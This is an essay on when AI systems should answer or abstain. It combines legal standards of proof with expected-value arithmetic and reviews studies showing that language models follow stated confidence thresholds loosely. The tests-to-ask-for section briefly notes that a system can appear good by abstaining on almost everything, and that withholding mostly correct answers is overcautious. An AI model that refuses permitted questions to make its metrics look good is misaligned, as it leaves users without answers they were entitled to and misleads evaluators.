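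A search can be treated in the same way. Let c be its cost and s the chance that it finds a reliable answer, and suppose that a failed search leaves the system's confidence unchanged. For a system that is already above its threshold, a successful search raises the average payoff from p − (1 − p)L to 1, which is a gain of (1 − p)(1 + L). It should therefore answer without searching only if

p > 1 − c/(s(1 + L))

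With an L of 9, a cost of 0.05 and an even chance of success, this comes to 0.99. A system with a confidence of 0.95 should therefore search first, even though it is above the ordinary threshold of 0.9. A system below 0.9 should also search, because the average gain of 0.5 is ten times the cost. The 0.9 threshold applies only after a search has failed.

A failed search is often evidence. If a system is fairly sure that a court case exists but searches for it and finds no trace, its confidence should fall sharply.

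Thomson describes something close to this rule in everyday life. Someone who put cold chicken in the icebox this morning can say in the afternoon that they know it is there, since a mistake would mean only a short walk and a small disappointment for the listener. If a mistake would be terrible, they should get up and look. Thomson says this is because the speaker must be surer of having a guarantee. Applying the formula has a similar result but doesn't require a guarantee. When L rises from 9 to 99, the confidence needed to skip the search rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

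### When the best of many answers is still unlikely

So far the patient has had one of two illnesses, but many questions have dozens of possible answers. Suppose a driver asks why their car won't start. The system assigns a 40% probability to a flat battery, 9% each to a faulty starter motor and a blocked fuel filter, and 8% each to a blown fuse and a bad ignition switch. Rarer faults share the remaining 26%. The battery is more than four times as likely as any other single fault, but there is still a 60% chance that something else is the cause.

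Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, would have a civil court find for the battery. Cheng argues that the preponderance standard compares stories and that the usual figure of 0.5 is an oversimplification. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that a driver was speeding and that the crash caused her neck injury. She shows each to a probability of 0.6, and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is only 0.36, so she loses under a threshold of 0.5, even though she has proved each part of her case. Cheng would instead compare her story with each alternative separately. The alternatives have probabilities of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so she wins.

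This is a poor rule for deciding whether to answer. With an error penalty of 1, naming the battery has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and that would not change if the nearest rival were at 39%. Comparing an answer with its rivals shows which is best, but whether the best answer is worth giving depends only on its own probability. Cheng concedes that if trials exist to maximise social welfare, assessing each story in isolation is "almost certainly suboptimal". A court at least has to decide for somebody, whereas an AI system has to pick an answer only when silence would be as bad as an error.

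#### Starting the candidates level

Cheng also explains the blue bus case by arguing that courts, out of fairness, first treat the two sides' stories as equally probable. They then consider only how much more probable the evidence is if one story is true than if the other is. Blue Bus would own about the same share of the town's buses whichever company's bus was involved, so its market share gives a court almost no reason to favor either story.

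Cheng acknowledges that this makes courts less accurate, because it leads them to neglect base rates. He illustrates the point with a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. The chance that it was blue is only 41%, because the witness will mistake many green taxis for blue ones. Anyone who assumed at the start that the two colours were equally likely would put the chance at 80%.

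Fairness may require a court to begin by treating both parties' claims as equally likely, but a doctor need not assume that a rare disease is as likely as a common one. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, separates the strength of evidence from the probability that results once base rates are included. A symptom may be ten times as common in one disease as in another, but if the first disease is a hundred times rarer, a patient with the symptom is still ten times as likely to have the second. An AI system that gave every disease equal starting odds, as courts do for the parties in Cheng's account, would badly overdiagnose rare diseases.

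#### Relative plausibility

*Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (Pardo and Allen, 2018) defends a comparative theory that doesn't use numbers. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein describe the court as looking for the explanation that makes most sense, judged by criteria such as its coherence and how much of the evidence it covers. In a civil case, the better explanation wins. *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof* (Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou) explains that criminal cases are stricter. The prosecution needs a plausible explanation, but the court must still acquit if there is also a plausible explanation consistent with innocence, even a less plausible one.

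The civil version has the same weakness as Cheng's rule when the system can abstain. The criminal version suggests checking for any plausible alternative that would be dangerous to miss. If a headache is 92% likely to come from tension and 3% likely to come from bleeding in the brain, "It's tension" is a bad answer.

However, "plausible" is vague. Nance objects that the theory doesn't settle how strong a doubt must be before it counts as reasonable. Biedermann and colleagues respond by treating each judgement of plausibility as a decision with losses attached, which reintroduces numbers. Suppose missing a bleed has a loss of 200 and an urgent check has a loss of 2. The system should then recommend the check whenever the chance of a bleed is above 1%.

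### When a ranked list is better than silence

For the driver with the dead car, the system can list all five likely faults, from most to least likely, instead of answering "It's the battery" or "I don't know". The driver can then test them one by one. There is a 74% chance that the fault is on the list. If each test reduces the value by 0.05, the driver will make an average of 2.87 tests, so the list is worth about 0.74 − 0.14, or 0.60. Flatly stating that it's the battery was worth −0.2 when the driver acted on that answer without testing.

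The list should continue as long as the next fault is worth testing. By the time the driver reaches the ignition switch, the four faults above it have been ruled out, so the chance that the switch is the cause has risen from 8% to about 24% (0.08/0.34), far above the 5% that makes a test worthwhile. A fault that started at 1% would not be worth adding after the switch, since its chance would have risen to only about 4% (0.01/0.26).

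This works only if the driver can easily recognise the right answer. Someone who finds a loose white pill and asks what it is can't test five candidates at home, and may believe the first one listed or the one they were hoping for. A pharmacist could check the same list against the markings on the pill. Lists also suit readers who need a range of possibilities, such as a doctor deciding which tests to order. If some candidates are much more dangerous than others, the order should reflect the harm of missing them as well as their probability. Otherwise, a list of possible causes of a headache would put a brain bleed at the bottom, below several kinds of ordinary headache.

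The system can also give a broader answer. The battery, starter motor, fuse and ignition switch are all electrical, so it can be 65% confident that the fault is electrical. This answer is less useful than naming the part. If a correct broad answer is worth 0.8 and the penalty for an error is still 1, the threshold is 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The system's confidence is above that, so it can answer. Cheng notes that courts restrict this kind of grouping. A defendant may say "I wasn't speeding", which covers many possible speeds, but may not combine separate issues by saying that either he wasn't speeding or the injury was an old one. An AI system has no reason to follow that restriction and can group answers in whatever way helps the user decide what to do next.

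### Which worries are about fairness to a defendant

Several of the legal arguments have little to do with sore throats and cars. A threshold can change how people behave at the stadium, but not how a virus behaves. Courts start both parties on an equal footing because each is entitled to an impartial hearing, but a diagnosis has no parties. Part of Thomson's objection to convicting Tice is that it is unjust to punish someone based on a lucky guess, even if he turns out to be guilty. A patient correctly diagnosed from population rates has not suffered that kind of injustice.

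The worries about misleading the user and about missing evidence do apply to ordinary questions, because they concern the person who relies on the answer.

High confidence is not enough to answer a question about what a particular person did if it rests only on statistics about a group. Suppose a teacher asks an AI system whether a student used a chatbot to write an essay, and the system's only evidence is that 92% of the essays on that course came from chatbots. With a threshold of 0.9, it would say yes for every student in the class, including those who wrote their own essays. Once students realised this, they would have less reason to write their own. The system should abstain on whether this student cheated and suggest that the teacher ask to see drafts or talk to the student about the essay. If the teacher asks whether to change the assignment, the 92% figure is the evidence they need.

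## Getting a system to follow the chosen threshold

A deployer who has chosen a threshold of 0.9 still has to make the system apply it. The deployer can state the rule in the prompt, choose a model whose developer trained it on the rule, or impose an external threshold. In experiments so far, models have followed stated thresholds loosely or not at all. External thresholds work better, but mainly on questions similar to those the deployer used to calibrate them.

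### What following a threshold requires

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, identifies three requirements for following a threshold. The system needs the option to abstain and a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it has to compare that estimate with the threshold.

A system can meet two of these requirements and still fail. If a form has no "don't know" option, even a system with excellent confidence scores has to guess. If a system is equally confident in every answer, a threshold will either allow them all or block them all. And a system might report its confidence accurately when asked but ignore it when deciding whether to answer.

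Nobody can directly observe the estimate a model acts on, but some behaviour shows that it isn't following the threshold. A system that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, because the higher threshold doesn't make its answer more likely to be right. The share of questions it answers should therefore never rise with the threshold. If it does, the system isn't applying the threshold properly, unless the stated number somehow changed its confidence. Passing this check is only weak evidence of compliance, since a system that always abstains would also pass.

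The score provides another check. If a is the share of a system's answers that are right, and the error penalty matches the threshold t, its answers score (a − t)/(1 − t) on average. This is positive only when a is greater than t. With a 75% threshold, a system that gets fewer than 75% of its answers right would have scored better by never answering.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a stated scoring rule on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. To each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, they added a line saying that abstaining would earn 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 of the credit for a right answer. In another condition, they told the models never to abstain.

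Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more often when the threshold was higher. Stating the rule also improved scores at the 0.5 threshold, where GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at the 0.75 threshold, and fewer than 90% at 0.9.

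Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. The scores alone can't establish this, because a model that ignores the threshold can do as badly as one that overestimates its chances of being right. But poor estimates do seem to cause some of the problem, since a simple way of improving them helped. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. This raised scores at every threshold, and GPT-5's score at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

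Models appear to follow an all-or-nothing instruction more easily than one that requires adjusting by degrees. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, abstained on 63.2% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but on only 1.5% when the prompt told it never to abstain.

#### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, made almost no adjustment to the stated penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, equivalent to confidence thresholds from 0.09 to 0.99. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models answered nearly everything even when the penalty was 100. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

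The researchers then applied the rule on the models' behalf, counting every answer with a stated confidence below the threshold as an abstention. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's exam score from −0.688 to −0.004, on a penalty-adjusted scale where always abstaining scores 0. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged only 0.51, so it had been expressing doubt but answering anyway.

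Gemini 3 Flash improved only from −0.517 to −0.169. Its average stated confidence was 0.89, far above its accuracy, and applying the rule correctly can't make up for such a poor estimate. None of the ten models rose above 0.

#### Thresholds stated as percentages

Kumaran and colleagues, whose work on implicit thresholds is discussed above, found that models responded much more strongly when given a percentage. They told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated level, and varied that level from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The stated level and GPT-4o's own confidence predicted its abstentions about equally well, as they should if it was comparing the two.

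But the comparison was skewed and imprecise. In the statistical model that the researchers fitted, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

stated threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, this comes to a stated threshold of about 46%. A deployer who wanted GPT-4o to start answering these questions at 80% would therefore have had to ask for 46%. If the deployer asked for 90%, the formula would require a confidence of 104%, so GPT-4o would be more likely to abstain than answer even when it was certain.

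GPT-4o also changed its behaviour only gradually as the stated threshold rose. When its confidence is 80%, the fitted model predicts that it would abstain 24% of the time at a threshold of 10% and 80% of the time at a threshold of 90%. A compliant system would switch from never abstaining to always abstaining as the threshold passed 80%. The prompt offered an "oracle" to consult, which may explain some of GPT-4o's caution.

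The same prompt barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore come from the best of 20 wordings, and a deployer's first attempt could easily do much worse.

#### Naming the abstention reply

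In a November 2026 study, Moon separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the threshold number. The main experiments used 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), taken from different stages of training. For each question, the prompt stated a threshold in the format that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. In some conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

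That line raised average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, which is the wrong direction. Other changes of wording also mattered far more than the threshold did:

| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule at 0.75, plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |
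| Rule at 0.75, second paraphrase | 10% |
| Rule at 0.75, original wording | 20% |
| Rule at 0.75, expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Rule at 0.75, first paraphrase | 35% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule at 0.75, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The "I abstain" line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no rule, so the increase from 20% to 91% does not by itself show that the models had started to follow the threshold.

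The flat response may not be a failure to follow the threshold. Abstention was already 93% at a threshold of 0.5, so it had little room to rise, and a model that put nearly every answer below 0.5 would be right to abstain throughout. OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at that threshold, and when Moon made it answer them, only 32% of its answers were right. But this explanation doesn't cover the prompts without the line, where abstention had plenty of room to rise. Across five thresholds, the models declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent, and for one version of OLMo 3 the figure was 40%.

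Moon also tested the comparison by itself. The prompt showed a model its own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer and posed only the abstract choice. Two of the larger models tested, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when the prompt included their answers. But on ordinary questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt won't necessarily compare its own confidence with a threshold.

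#### Why the results differ

Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Moon's models have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested. On a similar set of questions, none of Moon's four finished models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. But Wang's models included some large ones, and they hardly responded to the threshold either.

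The form of the instruction seems to matter too. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, so a model had to work out the threshold before applying it. Kumaran and colleagues gave the threshold directly, told the model to rate its confidence first, and made abstaining one of five numbered options. Moon reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that supports this explanation: models made better choices when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value. A deployer who relies on the prompt should therefore state the threshold as a percentage, name the reply that counts as abstaining, and ask for the confidence estimate as a separate step. Even then, the model will follow the stated threshold only roughly.

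Jurors seem to respond to numbers better than small models do. In mock-jury studies published in 1985, Kagehiro and Stanton found that numerical definitions of the standards of proof shifted verdicts, while the usual verbal definitions did not. With Moon's models, a few words about how to abstain changed behaviour greatly, but the number hardly affected it. Replacing "answer only if you are very confident" with "answer only above 0.9" might therefore help a jury more than a chatbot. However, a shift in verdicts is evidence only that the jurors moved in the right direction. Most of the frontier models also moved in the right direction, but at the higher thresholds they still scored worse than they would have by never answering.

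### Training a model on the rule

A developer can try to train the model to follow a stated threshold. Moon did this with OLMo 3 7B, using 2,276 trivia questions and an estimate of how likely the model was to answer each one correctly. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, the training rewarded an answer only if the estimate was above that threshold, and otherwise rewarded abstaining.

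The model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had never seen in training. If it had learned the rule, it would have answered more questions at 0.3. It answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. Very few training answers had met the 0.9 threshold, so the model may have learned only to abstain when the threshold was high.

Training on four thresholds worked better than training on two. Coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The model also scored above zero at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training, but at 0.75 it did no better than always abstaining.

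The learned behaviour was also fragile. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions to at least 93% at a threshold of 0.75. The model trained on four thresholds also went back to answering 93% of questions. A deployer could add a line like that to save screen space and stop the threshold from working without realising it.

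Training may still work despite these failures. The same method gave better results on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088, although Moon ran this only once. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that a single model trained to adapt to the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models they trained for each penalty beat an external threshold at high penalties. A developer with three fixed tiers might therefore do better to train a version of the model for each tier than one version that reads the threshold from the prompt.

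### Applying the threshold outside the model

With an external threshold, the model no longer has to make the comparison. A deployer can set one up in four steps:

1. Get a confidence score for each candidate answer. Moon showed the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, asked whether it was correct, and used the probability that the model assigned to each of the two possible replies.
2. Recalibrate the scores on questions with known answers, by checking how often answers with a given score turn out to be right.
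3. Withhold every answer whose recalibrated confidence is below the threshold.
4. Test the result on new questions that played no part in the recalibration.

Suppose 200 answers have raw scores of about 0.95, and 150 of them are right. Recalibration replaces 0.95 with 0.75, so answers with that raw score will pass a threshold of 0.7 but not one of 0.9. Moon's recalibration method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two scores. It can correct scores that are all too high, but if a right answer and a wrong one have the same raw score, they will still have the same score after recalibration.

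Coverage can't rise with an external threshold, because any answer that clears 0.9 also clears 0.5. Moon compared this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The scores use the error penalty that matches each threshold:

| Threshold | Method | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 0.18 |
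| 0.75 | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.01 |

(These are averages over 12 versions of the models, which is how the last score can be slightly positive when average accuracy is just under 90%.)

At 0.5 the external threshold was clearly better, mainly because it let through many more answers. At 0.75 the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also gave the external threshold an advantage, because Moon recalibrated the scores on questions from the same set, though never on the question being scored.

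Recalibration was essential. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to OLMo 3's raw confidence scores, the result was −0.887, far worse than never answering. Recalibrating with 100 labelled questions raised the result to −0.042, while using 200 raised it to 0.023 and using 2,540 raised it to 0.036. A few hundred labelled questions therefore provided most of the benefit, at least for this model and this kind of question.

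#### Calibrating on the wrong questions

Moon's questions came from two sets, TriviaQA, which contains general trivia, and PopQA, which asks about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Recalibrating on one set and testing on the other gave very different results depending on which set came first. When recalibrated on TriviaQA, the system answered 29% of the PopQA questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than both always abstaining and the "I abstain" line. When recalibrated on PopQA, it was too cautious on TriviaQA but still beat the line at a threshold of 0.5.

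This is probably because the same raw score can correspond to different accuracy on different kinds of question. A raw score of 0.95 might go with 80% accuracy on common trivia but only 50% on obscure people. Software calibrated on the trivia questions would then let the obscure answers through at a threshold of 0.75. A pharmacy chain that recalibrates on general-knowledge questions takes the same risk, so it needs labelled examples of its own customers' questions. Those cost more because a pharmacist has to check the answers.

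#### Results on newer models

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a confidence cut-off on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, using 817 multiple-choice questions that target common misconceptions. Each model listed the information it would need to answer a question and rated its confidence in each item. It could answer only if the average rating reached the cut-off.

At a cut-off of 0.9, the models gave wrong answers to 8.9% of the questions, compared with 13.1% when they reasoned step by step and had to answer. Right answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 78.6%, so the cut-off withheld about two right answers for each error it prevented. With an error penalty of 9, the average score improved greatly, from −0.31 to −0.01. But 89.7% of the answers they gave were right, just short of the 90% above which answering scores better than abstaining from every question.

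Moving the cut-off had little effect over most of its range, evidently because the models rated most items very highly. Coverage was 94.5% at 0.5 and 93.7% at 0.8, then fell to 87.6% at 0.9. Şenol recommends treating the cut-off as an empirical setting rather than a calibrated probability. The ratings could still supply the raw score in the four steps above if the deployer recalibrated them. Asking for the ratings separately also takes three model calls per question instead of one.

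### What conformal risk control guarantees

Recalibration gives a deployer a best estimate, with no guarantee about how far off it might be. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that provides a guarantee. The deployer chooses a target error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 1 in 10. The method then uses labelled questions to find a cut-off with at most a 1-in-10 chance that the true error rate among the answers given exceeds the target.

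In the version that Kotte describes, software starts with the strictest cut-off and works down. At each one it takes the error rate among the labelled answers that pass and adds a safety margin for bad luck. It stops when the total exceeds the target, and keeps the lowest cut-off that passed. In the simplest version, the margin for n answers and a 1-in-10 chance of failure is

√(ln 20/(2n))

For 1,000 answers, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a cut-off can meet a 10% error target with at most 61 errors. For 200 answers, the margin is 8.7 points, which allows only two errors. For 100 answers, the margin alone exceeds 10 points, so no cut-off can meet the target, even if every answer is right.

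The method requires neither well-calibrated confidence nor knowledge of how the model works, but it assumes that the labelled questions are independent random draws from the same population as the questions the system will receive. To test what happens when that assumption fails, Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, in cases where the model's overall error rate was above the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A version that kept adjusting its cut-off as results came in did no better on these, although it helped a lot when the questions changed gradually. A separate monitor rightly certified none of the 16, but it was given the correct answer to every question, and few deployers have that for the questions their users ask.

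Even when its assumptions hold, conformal risk control may fail to certify any cut-off. Kotte tried it on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, and at strict targets it certified a cut-off in only 80, even with the best of three safety margins. Kotte therefore recommends first checking whether the target is feasible, then choosing the confidence score and the margin, and checking again whenever the questions change.

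The guarantee also limits only the average error rate, so it has the same weakness as the 5% target discussed earlier. A deployer who wants every answer to have at least a 0.9 chance of being right still needs calibrated scores.

### How much data a high threshold takes

Higher thresholds can also require more training data. *Answer or Abstain* (November 2026) mathematically analyses a learner that must learn from labelled yes-or-no examples both what to answer and when to abstain. At a threshold of t, a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − t) less than a right one. If the learner never abstains, the number of examples it needs to get within a given distance of a perfect score grows in proportion to that gap. A threshold of 0.9 therefore requires about five times as many examples as a threshold of 0.5, and 0.99 requires about 50 times as many as 0.5.

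Abstaining can reduce the shortfall from a perfect score, but only at thresholds above 0.5. The more likely answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least half the time, so at lower thresholds the learner has no reason to abstain. Abstaining can reduce the shortfall by a factor of at most 2 at a threshold of 0.75 and at most 5 at 0.9. How much of this reduction a learner can achieve depends on the kind of problem.

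Suppose a drug is safe up to some unknown dose and dangerous above it. The learner can abstain between the highest dose known to be safe and the lowest known to be dangerous, and answer everywhere else, so a higher threshold takes hardly any more data. Now suppose the drug works only within an unknown range of doses. A learner that has seen only ineffective doses can't rule out a narrow effective range between any two of them, so it would have to abstain almost everywhere to avoid errors. For problems like this, abstaining reduces the data required by only a roughly constant factor, and the amount still grows with 1/(1 − t).

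The result assumes error-free labels and a perfect rule for the learner to find, and it leaves out constant factors, so nobody can use it to calculate how many questions a chatbot needs. It also concerns learning a task from scratch. Setting a cut-off on an existing model's scores is a much smaller job, as Moon's 200 labelled questions suggest. In practice, a developer may need little extra data for a high threshold in one subject and a great deal in another.

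### Tests to ask for

A supplier that reports only how often its system abstains has shown very little about whether the system follows a threshold. A buyer or auditor should ask for these results:

1. Coverage on the same questions at three or more thresholds, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. It should fall as the threshold rises, and hardly any question should go from declined to answered.
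2. The accuracy of the answers at each threshold, and the score compared with both always answering and always abstaining. A system that loses to either isn't worth using at that threshold.
3. The accuracy of the answers that the system withheld, which the supplier can find by making it answer those questions. If 85% of the answers withheld at 0.75 would have been right, the system is much too cautious. Without this test, a supplier could look good by abstaining on almost everything.
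4. The same results with different wording, including a paraphrase of the rule and a request for short replies.
5. The same results on the buyer's own questions, which the supplier must not have used for recalibration.
6. The rule for counting a reply as an abstention, with a sample that people have checked. For one of Moon's reasoning models, the abstention rate was 20% when a language model judged the content of each reply, and 1% when software looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence.

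The number of test questions matters as much as the choice of tests. If the true accuracy is 90%, a test with 100 answers will usually come within about 6 percentage points of it, and a test with 1,000 answers within about 2. High thresholds need more answers, because errors are rare. A system that is right only 98% of the time when it answers has a 13% chance of making no mistakes in 100 answers, so a perfect result on a test that small can't support a threshold of 0.99. The buyer should count only the questions the system answered, since a system with 4% coverage needs 25,000 questions to produce 1,000 answers.

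The results apply to one model with one prompt and one population of questions. The contract should therefore require the supplier to repeat the tests whenever it updates the model or edits the prompt, and at regular intervals in case users start asking different questions.

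## The case for and against developers setting the threshold

Developers largely decide how readily their models guess, and the models differ widely. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

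### What a hallucination rate measures

A hallucination rate isn't a threshold, although raising the threshold normally lowers it. For the 1,000 questions in the earlier table, the rates would be:

| Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 127 | 100 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 57 | 300 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 600 | 2% |

A more knowledgeable system, also well calibrated, might have a confidence of 0.95 on 900 questions and 0.3 on the other 100. At a threshold of 0.9, it would give 45 wrong answers and abstain 100 times, so its rate would be 31%. Two developers could therefore choose the same threshold and end up with rates of 2% and 31%, even though the system with the worse rate would give more than twice as many right answers.

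A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In the September 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI gave a likely reason in 2025. A model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

Still, developers can change how much a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The new model therefore abstained on many questions that its predecessor would have got wrong. OpenAI may have raised the implicit threshold, improved the model's confidence estimates or both. Some of this improvement may have been lost in GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate was 59%, but the firm's November article refers to version 1.1 of the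 test, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

The test's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in September, got 67% right and scored 43, so it got about 24% wrong. With an error penalty of 3, its score would have been about −5 (67 − 3 × 24). A user who weighs errors that heavily would have been slightly better off if the model had never answered.

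### What the developers' rules say about uncertainty

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, doesn't give a number. The October 2025 version ranks five outcomes, from a confident right answer down through a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong answer. Very different scores fit that ranking:

| Outcome | Cautious developer | Bold developer |
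|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | −0.1 |
| Confident wrong answer | −3 | −0.2 |

Both developers' scores follow the ranking, but they lead to different thresholds. With the cautious scores, a model should abstain when its confidence is below 0.56, hedge between 0.56 and 0.91, and answer without hedging above that. With the bold scores, it should hedge from 0.11 and answer without hedging from 0.33, so it would state some claims as fact when its confidence in them was below 0.5.

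The document gives more guidance in words. OpenAI wants a model to express uncertainty whenever the uncertainty should affect what the user does, and to be more cautious when an error could do serious harm. Given a blurry photo of a pill bottle, for example, the model shouldn't guess that the pills are ibuprofen or reply only "I can't answer that". It should ask for the name on the label. For legal, medical and financial questions, the model should by default give information without a definitive verdict. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, it should explain the likely cause and when to see a doctor, but shouldn't simply announce a diagnosis.

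Models should avoid giving their uncertainty as a percentage unless someone asks for it. Conversational phrases are easier to read, but a user who needs to be 95% sure can't tell whether "I think" means 60% or 90% confidence.

OpenAI classes the advice on uncertainty as a guideline, the lowest of the five levels of authority in its *Model Release Notes*, so deployers and users can override it. The company revised the document again in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It has also described the Model Spec as a target for its models, so the presence of a rule there does not prove that they already follow it.

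Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour instead of listing rules. It says Claude should be calibrated and should acknowledge when it doesn't know something, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

Developers can reasonably defend leaving out a number, since no single threshold would suit use both in a pharmacy and on a mountainside. But they could publish how coverage and accuracy change as the stated threshold rises, so that deployers know what they are buying, without committing to one threshold for everyone.

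### What developers can do that others can't

A developer can retrain a model that guesses too much, while a deployer can usually only filter its answers or reword the prompt. Because models have followed thresholds stated in prompts only loosely, this difference is a strong reason to give developers much of the responsibility.

Developers also have the training data, which can help them predict where a model will guess badly. Kalai and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a model learns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, during the first stage of its training. They prove that its rate of false answers will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong. A developer could use such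 counts to decide which subjects need the most testing, but would still have to run the tests because later training changes the model.

Another advantage is that developers could spot errors that recur across many businesses. If a model gives the same wrong dose to one customer at each of 500 pharmacies, each pharmacy sees only one mistake, but the developer could see the pattern if it had some way of learning that the answers were wrong.

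Finally, most users will never choose a threshold. Somebody has to pick a default for them, and the developer is the only party involved in every conversation.

But a developer who can measure calibration won't necessarily achieve it. Humanity's Last Exam, the question set mentioned earlier, also measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had a calibration error above 70% on it. Those models are now old and the questions were unusually hard, but the developers could have run the same test before release.

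### Costs that developers don't know or don't pay

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the value of an answer depends on its context. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. A developer can train a model to recognise that difference, but the developer can't know whether the person asking about the elevator is writing a novel or planning to move a piano in it.

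A single default threshold can lower users' scores when their error penalties differ. Suppose half the users asking the 1,000 questions have an error penalty of 1 and the other half have a penalty of 9. With the right threshold for each group, they score 646 and 280, an average of 463. The best shared threshold in the table is 0.75, which gives them 586 and 130, an average of 358. The score falls by 60 for the group with the lower penalty and by 150 for the group with the higher one.

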